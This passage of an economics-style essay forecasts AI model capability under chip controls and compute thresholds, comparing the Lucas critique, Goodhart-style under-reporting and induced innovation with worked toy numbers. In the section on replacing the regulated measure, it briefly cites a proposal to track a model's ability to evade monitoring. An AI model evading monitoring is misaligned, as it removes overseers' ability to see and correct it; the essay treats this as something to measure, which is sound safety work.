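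**On the Goodhart reading**, the lab used $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP but reported exactly the EU's threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. It left more than half of its compute out of the count, perhaps by treating the generation of training data as a separate project. The EU's 30% tolerance for error is too small to explain the omission, because a figure that is 30% too low implies true compute of $1.43 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which accounts for only 2.3 of the 5.7 points.

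If induced innovation is the explanation, the compute count is complete, and efficiency rose 21.5-fold in two years instead of 9-fold, or 4.6-fold a year instead of threefold. The lab had too few chips for a larger run, so it worked on getting more capability from each operation.

The invented accounts below show what the lab would have done in each case, in units of $10^{24}$ FLOP. They assume that the lab normally uses 20 units for experiments and that an operation in post-training improves the model as much as one in initial training.

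| Reading | Experiments | Initial training | Extra post-training and data generation | Public figure | Figure given to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Goodhart | 20 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Induced | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The public figure is the same in every row. The data centre's job log would distinguish the mechanisms, because it lists every task the lab ran, with its chip-hours, its date and the model files it read and wrote. If the log contains no extra work on this model, neither the Lucas nor the Goodhart reading can be right. If it does, an auditor would check whether experiments fell by the same amount, whether the fall began when news of the restriction arrived, and whether the lab included the extra work in the figure it gave the regulator. If the lab both cut experiments and under-reported the extra work, both readings would be partly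 right.

The file records matter because the lab chooses its own labels. An auditor who adds up everything marked "training" will miss a job that the lab marked "research". The auditor can avoid relying on the labels by tracing the released model back through each earlier version and through the data that other models generated for it. This requires that the lab kept its records and that the auditor has access to any outside company that produced some of the data.

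An auditor can use the log to rule out induced innovation, but not to confirm it. If the accounts show no irregularities, the auditor knows only that the model is better than expected for its compute. The auditor could measure how much the new method contributed by retraining a smaller version of the model with the old method. To show that scarcity caused the gain, the auditor would also need evidence that the lab moved researchers to work on saving compute because of the shortage, and that labs with plenty of chips had not made the same gain independently.

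### Explanations that need none of the three

The forecast may be based on the wrong rate of progress. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold gains a year, $A$ would be 36 after two years and the formula would give 123.3. With RAND's figure of 2.8-fold a year, it would give 113.4. The lab's score falls between these two predictions, and both are for a world without government restrictions. To attribute the gap to regulation, an analyst has to measure the rate at comparable unrestricted labs over the same two years instead of relying on an average.

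Errors in compute estimates are about as large. The lab supplied the number in this example, but outsiders estimate many published totals. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, its average error is a factor of 2.2, equivalent to 5.1 points. Several small errors can also add up. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and the lab's figure is unintentionally 30% too low, only 1.4 of the 5.7 points remain.

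Outsiders who estimate training compute from hardware can miss unrecorded chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled public data on 500 large AI systems built since 2019. They estimate that the collection covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in such systems. It includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Someone who finds one of a lab's data centres in such a list and multiplies its speed by the length of the training run could easily get $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model that used $2.4 \times 10^{25}$, even if the lab concealed nothing. Pilz and colleagues also note that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies rent capacity remotely.

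A lab that hides smuggled chips has incomplete records because of the ban on those chips. But this is ordinary evasion, since the lab would want the chips even if no authority counted its training compute.

The most important rival explanation is the move towards inference, the compute that a model uses while it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examined what would follow if developers put most of their additional compute into this stage. Earlier studies had suggested that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

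$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

The missing factor of 2.4 is 0.38 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the weight of 0.7 gives 0.54 orders, or about 3.5 times as much compute per answer. If the true weight is anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the multiple is between 2.4 and 5.8. These increases are small by recent standards. Ord mentions that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. A lab that uses a few times more compute per answer will therefore beat the toy forecast without any change in training.

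Unlike most of the other explanations, this one is easy for an outsider to test, by rerunning the model with its reasoning limited to the length models used when the formula was fitted. If the score drops to about 114, longer reasoning explains the gap. Results on different tasks can also help. According to Ord, extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. A model that beats the forecast on those tasks and only matches it elsewhere has probably gained from inference.

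The test can miss compute that a lab spent on inference during training. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, played better by combining its own judgement with a search through thousands of possible moves. DeepMind then trained the program to predict the search's choices directly, and repeated the process. A language-model developer can do something similar by letting a model reason at length, keeping the best answers and training the next model on them. The next model then keeps the improvement even when its answers are limited in length. The compute used would appear in the job log as data generation, which the EU counts and most published totals omit.

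Regulation could have encouraged the move to inference, since training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer. By Ord's rule, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with almost $10^{27}$ if it could make good use of 10,000 times the usual inference. But OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, before the EU's duties applied to anyone. Ord attributes the shift to disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, possibly because developers were running out of good text. The industry would very likely have moved toward inference without any rules, although a developer just below a threshold has an extra reason to rely on it.

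### Three mechanisms in one chip

The H800, Nvidia's modified H100 for China, involves all three mechanisms. They are compatible explanations because each applies to a different group of people.

Goodhart's law explains why Nvidia made the H800, with links slow enough to pass the October 2022 test. Lucas's mechanism applies to Chinese companies that may have ordered more H800s than they needed before the rules tightened, although growing demand could also explain their orders. Induced innovation applies to DeepSeek's engineers, who worked around the slow links and got more from each chip.

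A forecaster who overlooks how the seller and the buyers respond to regulation will give the engineers too much credit. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 wrongly assumed that slower links would halve the H800's useful speed and that a lab would have half as many of the chips as it really bought. The forecaster would then count only a quarter of the lab's true compute. The lab's model would score 9 points above the prediction, and its methods would seem four times as efficient as they were, even though none of those 9 points came from invention.

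An experiment could separate the effect of the chip's design from that of the engineers' work by training the same model on equal numbers of H100s and H800s, once with ordinary software and once with DeepSeek's. With ordinary software, the difference in training time between the two chips would measure the delay from the slower links, and so how badly the 2022 test failed. If DeepSeek's software speeds up both chips by the same proportion, it is a general improvement that any lab could have wanted, and only an additional gain on the H800 would be specific to the restriction. That additional gain is probably smaller than the general one, since much of DeepSeek's effort went into traffic between servers, which the American rule had not slowed.

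## How each mechanism changes the forecast

The lab that scored 120 when the toy forecast gave 114.3 releases another model a year later and reports $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice as much as before. To predict the new score, a forecaster has to decide how to treat the 5.7-point error in the last forecast. That depends on what caused the error and whether the rule will still be in force.

### One year after the score of 120

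If efficiency triples for a third year, $A$ is 27, and the uncorrected formula gives

$$S = 100 + 15\log_{10}(27 \times 2) \approx 126.0$$

Under the Lucas reading, the lab is still moving compute from experiments to post-training. Under the Goodhart reading, it is still leaving more than half of its compute out of its report. Either way, the model again has 2.4 times the effective compute that the formula expects:

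$$S = 100 + 15\log_{10}(27 \times 2 \times 2.4) \approx 131.7$$

Under induced innovation, efficiency reached 21.5 after two years by growing 4.64-fold a year. Another year at that rate brings it to 100:

$$S = 100 + 15\log_{10}(100 \times 2) \approx 134.5$$

Suppose the government permanently lifts the rule before the lab plans the new model. A lab that had changed its plans moves the compute back to experiments and scores 126.0. A lab that had under-reported builds the same model it would have built under the rule and scores 131.7, but reports $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A lab that had invented better methods keeps them, and scores 131.7 even if its efficiency only triples that year, from 21.5 to 64.6.

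| | Lucas critique | Goodhart's law | Induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the rule stays | 131.7 | 131.7 | 134.5 |
| Score if the rule ends | 126.0 | 131.7 | 131.7 |
| Reported compute if the rule ends ($10^{25}$ FLOP) | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Error from adding 5.7 points to the formula, rule stays | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Error from adding 5.7 points to the formula, rule ends | +5.7 | +5.7 | 0 |

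Adding last year's error to the forecast works well while the rule lasts but can fail once the rule ends. In the Goodhart case, the formula is already correct when the lab reports honestly, so adding 5.7 points counts the same compute twice.

An error of 5.7 points equals nine or ten months of efficiency gains. The 2.8-point error is smaller, but it grows by the same amount every year while the faster growth continues. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to bad policy. If a government mistakes a cut in experiments for invention, it may conclude that its chip controls have made the lab more efficient. If it mistakes invention for under-reporting, it will pay for audits that find nothing.

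### Modelling the lab's decisions

Correcting for the Lucas critique means predicting what the lab will do under each rule. In the invented accounts behind the score of 120, the lab normally uses 10 units of compute for initial training and 20 for experiments. Suppose it moves $P$ units from experiments to post-training, and chooses $P$ to maximise

$$\ln(10 + P) + 2r\ln(20 - P)$$

The first term is the benefit to the model it is about to release, and the second is the benefit to later models. The 2 measures how much the lab cares about later models, which a chip rule shouldn't change. The rule does change $r$, the lab's estimate of the chance that it will have the chips to train them. The best choice is

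$$P = \frac{20(1-r)}{1+2r}$$

A lab that is sure of its supply ($r = 1$) moves nothing, and its next model scores 126.0. At $r = 1/2$ it moves 5 units, which gives the current model 1.5 times the usual compute. If the lab doubles everything the following year and its beliefs stay the same, the next model scores 128.6. To move the 14 units in the puzzle, the lab must put its chance of getting the chips at one in eight. Such pessimism, and therefore the Lucas explanation, is hard to believe if the lab has just signed a long lease on a data centre.

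A simpler method is to make a separate forecast for each policy and weight the forecasts by each policy's probability. With a 70% chance that the rule stays, the weighted average under the Lucas reading is 130.0. Neither policy leads to that score, so the two separate forecasts are more useful than their average.

The forecasts also need the right starting point, because a lab's expectations affect what it does before anyone knows the outcome. In the earlier example, a developer facing a 20% chance of a chip ban bought chips early and had 25,000 after the ban. A forecaster who started both scenarios from the developer's original plans would estimate 15,000.

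Both methods require information about what labs expect and how they divide their compute. Some information about compute allocation is becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates compute. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down, as the Lucas critique predicts. Expectations are harder to observe. Many other functions could also fit the same accounts as the one above, and each would predict something different under a new rule.

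### Forecasts of model counts

Published forecasts of how many models will exceed the legal thresholds make none of these corrections. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from the total compute the world will use for AI, which they assumed grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. For 2025 and 2026 they assigned 40% of this total to training released models, and for the next two years 30%. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

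| Models released by the end of | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP: median (90% range) | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% range. But they also used data from those years to build the method, and the first legal threshold came only in October 2023. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method will work now that large training runs carry legal duties. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, which would make the forecast too high.

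By the paper's own figures, this error seems small if developers only trim their plans. The medians for 2028 put 84 models between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about eight are less than 26% above $10^{25}$. If developers cut all eight runs to stay below that threshold, the number of models above it drops from 165 to 157. To bring the number down to 103, the bottom of the range, developers would have to cut every run planned at between $10^{25}$ and about $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to below $10^{25}$. In the toy forecast, the largest of those cuts means a loss of 11 points.

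A change in the law would have a much bigger effect. The EU can move its threshold, and raising it to $10^{26}$ would cut the 2028 median from 165 to 81 even if no developer changed its behaviour. The table already contains separate forecasts for both thresholds.

Companies can also choose not to release a model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Any rule that leads companies to hold models back would lower a count of released models without reducing what companies can do.

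Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts by projecting the size of the largest training run, then projects the number of notable models and how their compute compares with the largest. Its median forecast is about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts rely on the same Epoch database and neither has a term for policy.

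Epoch allows the number of models near the largest run to vary, partly because access to compute may change. A forecaster could use that input to represent chip controls. Epoch's conservative and aggressive scenarios, which have 10 and 80 models by 2027, instead vary investment and the number of developers able to compete.

A true count lower than either median won't be good evidence that developers are avoiding the thresholds. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below $10^{26}$ operations, probably because of better methods and ordinary decisions about cost.

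### Replacing the regulated measure

If a lab has adjusted the number that the law counts, a forecaster needs a number that the lab hasn't adjusted. In the puzzle, putting an auditor's total of $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP into the otherwise unchanged formula gives 131.7. But the formula's slope and constant come from published figures for older models, and most of those figures leave out later training stages, so there is little past data for fitting the formula to a more complete measure.

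Total training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference. According to Ansari, a model that would need $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if it answered in a single pass may need only $10^{24}$ if it can reason at length or try many answers.

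Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose putting both into one measure:

$$C = a\log(C_{\text{train}}) + b\log(C_{\text{inference}})$$

They call the formula imperfect. For a forecaster, the inference term must mean compute per task, because a model's total inference depends mostly on how many people use it. The formula's value also rises with inference without limit, although Ord points out that many current techniques reach a plateau that extra inference cannot exceed. Developers could respond to a combined limit by shifting compute to whichever stage $a$ and $b$ undervalue, so the weights would need regular re-estimation.

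A regulator would also face the problem that users can choose how long a model reasons after the developer has released it. Ord suggests avoiding this problem with two training-compute thresholds, for example $10^{26}$ FLOP for all models and $10^{24}$ FLOP for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. The lower threshold would cover far more models. In Kumar and Manning's data, 19 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2023, compared with four above $10^{25}$.

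Forecasters who test capability directly don't have to choose which kind of compute to measure. The capability scores that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark results use no compute figures, so a forecast based on them doesn't rely on a link between compute and capability that false reports or longer reasoning could break. But without that link, forecasters can't predict what a cut in chips will do.

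Attaching duties to any new measure will give companies a reason to change their results on it. One example would be pre-training loss, which Pachocki proposed as a partial basis for limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss is already an imperfect measure of capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, relays Anthropic's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own capability scale. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

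Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse by changing how it trains, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Losses are hard to compare even when companies report them honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their losses per token are 1.54 and 1.25, so the second model would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies could still change the figure in other ways.

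A forecaster can't prevent such drift but can watch for it by following at least one measure that has no legal consequences. If loss stops falling once legal duties depend on it, while scores on independent tests keep rising, the old relation between loss and test scores no longer holds. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

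### Letting efficiency respond to scarcity

To correct for induced innovation, a forecaster replaces the fixed tripling of $A$ with a rate that depends on the shortage:

$$\frac{A_{t+1}}{A_t} = 3\left(\frac{K^*_{t-\ell}}{K_{t-\ell}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the lab's compute, $K^*$ is the compute it would have had without the rule, and $\ell$ is the research lag in years. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly efficiency growth responds. If $\varepsilon = 0$, $A$ triples as before.

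One surprising score can't determine these numbers. If the lab in the puzzle had half of its normal compute and responded without a lag, $\varepsilon$ is 0.63. If it had a tenth, $\varepsilon$ is 0.19. The lag matters more for the next forecast. With a lag of one year, all of the 2.4-fold gain came in the second year, so efficiency grew 7.2-fold that year instead of the normal threefold. Another year at that rate gives a score of 137.4, compared with 134.5 if there was no lag. But if the lab has already found the easy savings and its growth returns to normal, the score is 131.7.

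Better estimates would require data on compute shortages and efficiency gains at many labs over many years. Studies of other industries are a poor substitute. For example, one study found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises the share of energy patents by 3.5%, but this measures how many patents inventors file rather than how much energy their inventions save.

Even the sign of $\varepsilon$ is uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a growth model in which scarce compute slows the improvement of methods. They forecast an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes people if the agent can complete it half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, efficiency grows according to

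$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the compute used for experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much experiments help, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of efficiency too.

If efficiency normally triples while compute grows 4.5-fold, $\lambda/\beta$ is $\ln 3/\ln 4.5 \approx 0.73$. The lab in the puzzle only doubled its training compute. If its experiments also doubled, its efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of $2^{0.73} \approx 1.66$ a year. Starting from 21.5, that leads to a score of 127.8, almost 7 points below the forecast with induced innovation. Scarcity slows efficiency growth in this forecast, whereas induced innovation has scarcity speeding it up.

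The same equation raises a problem for the Lucas reading. That lab cut its experiments to three-tenths of the normal amount. If it keeps them there, its methods will eventually be $0.3^{0.73} \approx 0.42$ times as efficient as they would have been, a loss of 5.7 points that cancels the entire gain from moving the compute to post-training. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of such an adjustment takes only months, so some of the loss may already show in the next model, and 131.7 is probably too high.

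Whitfill and colleagues used their model to study slower spending rather than regulation. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the model forecasts that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years.

These delays depend on an assumption they did not test. Their experiment compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rises with training compute at a similar rate in both. This supports the link between compute and ability when methods stay the same, but it doesn't show how experiments improve methods. For that, they relied on the steady growth of both OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons. Anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, could explain the trend equally well. The growth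 in time horizon also may not have been steady, since Epoch AI found that it sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In a variant of the model that includes researchers, halving the growth of compute alone slows efficiency growth by a quarter instead of a half, if researchers and compute have equal weight and had been growing at the same rate. Neither version lets a lab redirect its work towards saving compute, because the model has only one kind of efficiency. A restricted lab can also read what others publish, so it depends less on its own experiments than the equation implies. A forecaster should therefore treat $\varepsilon$ as the net result of two opposing effects and include negative values in the range for $\varepsilon$.

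### When the mechanism is unknown

Forecasters often know only that the old relation has stopped working, and one response is to drop the older data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures that OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss is between about 0.68 and 0.70. Crossing that interval would take 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one. If the new rate continues, a forecast based on a single line fitted to all the data would be badly wrong.

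No chip ban or training threshold that took effect in February 2026 explains this break. If the break had appeared at a Chinese lab, many people would have attributed it to export controls.

A shorter window makes the estimate less precise. If models appear at regular intervals, halving the window makes the error in the slope almost three times as large. For example, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. But within that period, the rate was 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1 and 13 from o1 to o3, so someone who used only the latest few months could have got either rate. The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's analysis of the whole frontier puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning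 models.

Short data windows can also mislead forecasters when buyers anticipate a regulation. A forecaster who uses only data from the months before an expected ban will mistake a rush to buy chips for a new trend.

The forecaster can also keep the old formula and add its latest error, which gives 131.7 in the puzzle. This reacts immediately to a change in level and needs only one new observation. But it treats the whole error as lasting, although some of it may come from a mistake in the compute estimate or a model that happened to turn out well. If a real change and a chance error of that size are equally plausible, a reasonable compromise is to add half the error, for a forecast of 128.8. This forecast will be somewhat wrong in either case, but it avoids the larger mistake of assuming the wrong one. Adding the latest error also doesn't correct for a change in growth, so under induced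 innovation the forecast falls further behind every year unless the forecaster keeps updating it.

The remaining option is to give a wider range. Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2026 reflects uncertainty about quantities such as the growth of compute, but it assumes a single model of how developers behave. To allow for the possibility that this model of behavior has stopped working, a range has to include forecasts from different mechanisms. For the lab in the puzzle, those forecasts run from 126.0, if the lab had changed its plans and the rule ends, to 137.4, if scarcity leads to invention after a one-year lag.

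This range covers more than a year and a half of efficiency gains, so it is of little use to a regulator who must decide now whether to prepare for a model that scores 130. A forecaster can raise the bottom of the range if the lab's job log shows that it neither hid compute nor moved any from experiments, the rule is certain to stay, and the forecaster is confident that the lab has better methods. The new bottom is 131.7 if those methods keep improving at a normal pace, or 127.8 if their improvement slows for lack of experiments.
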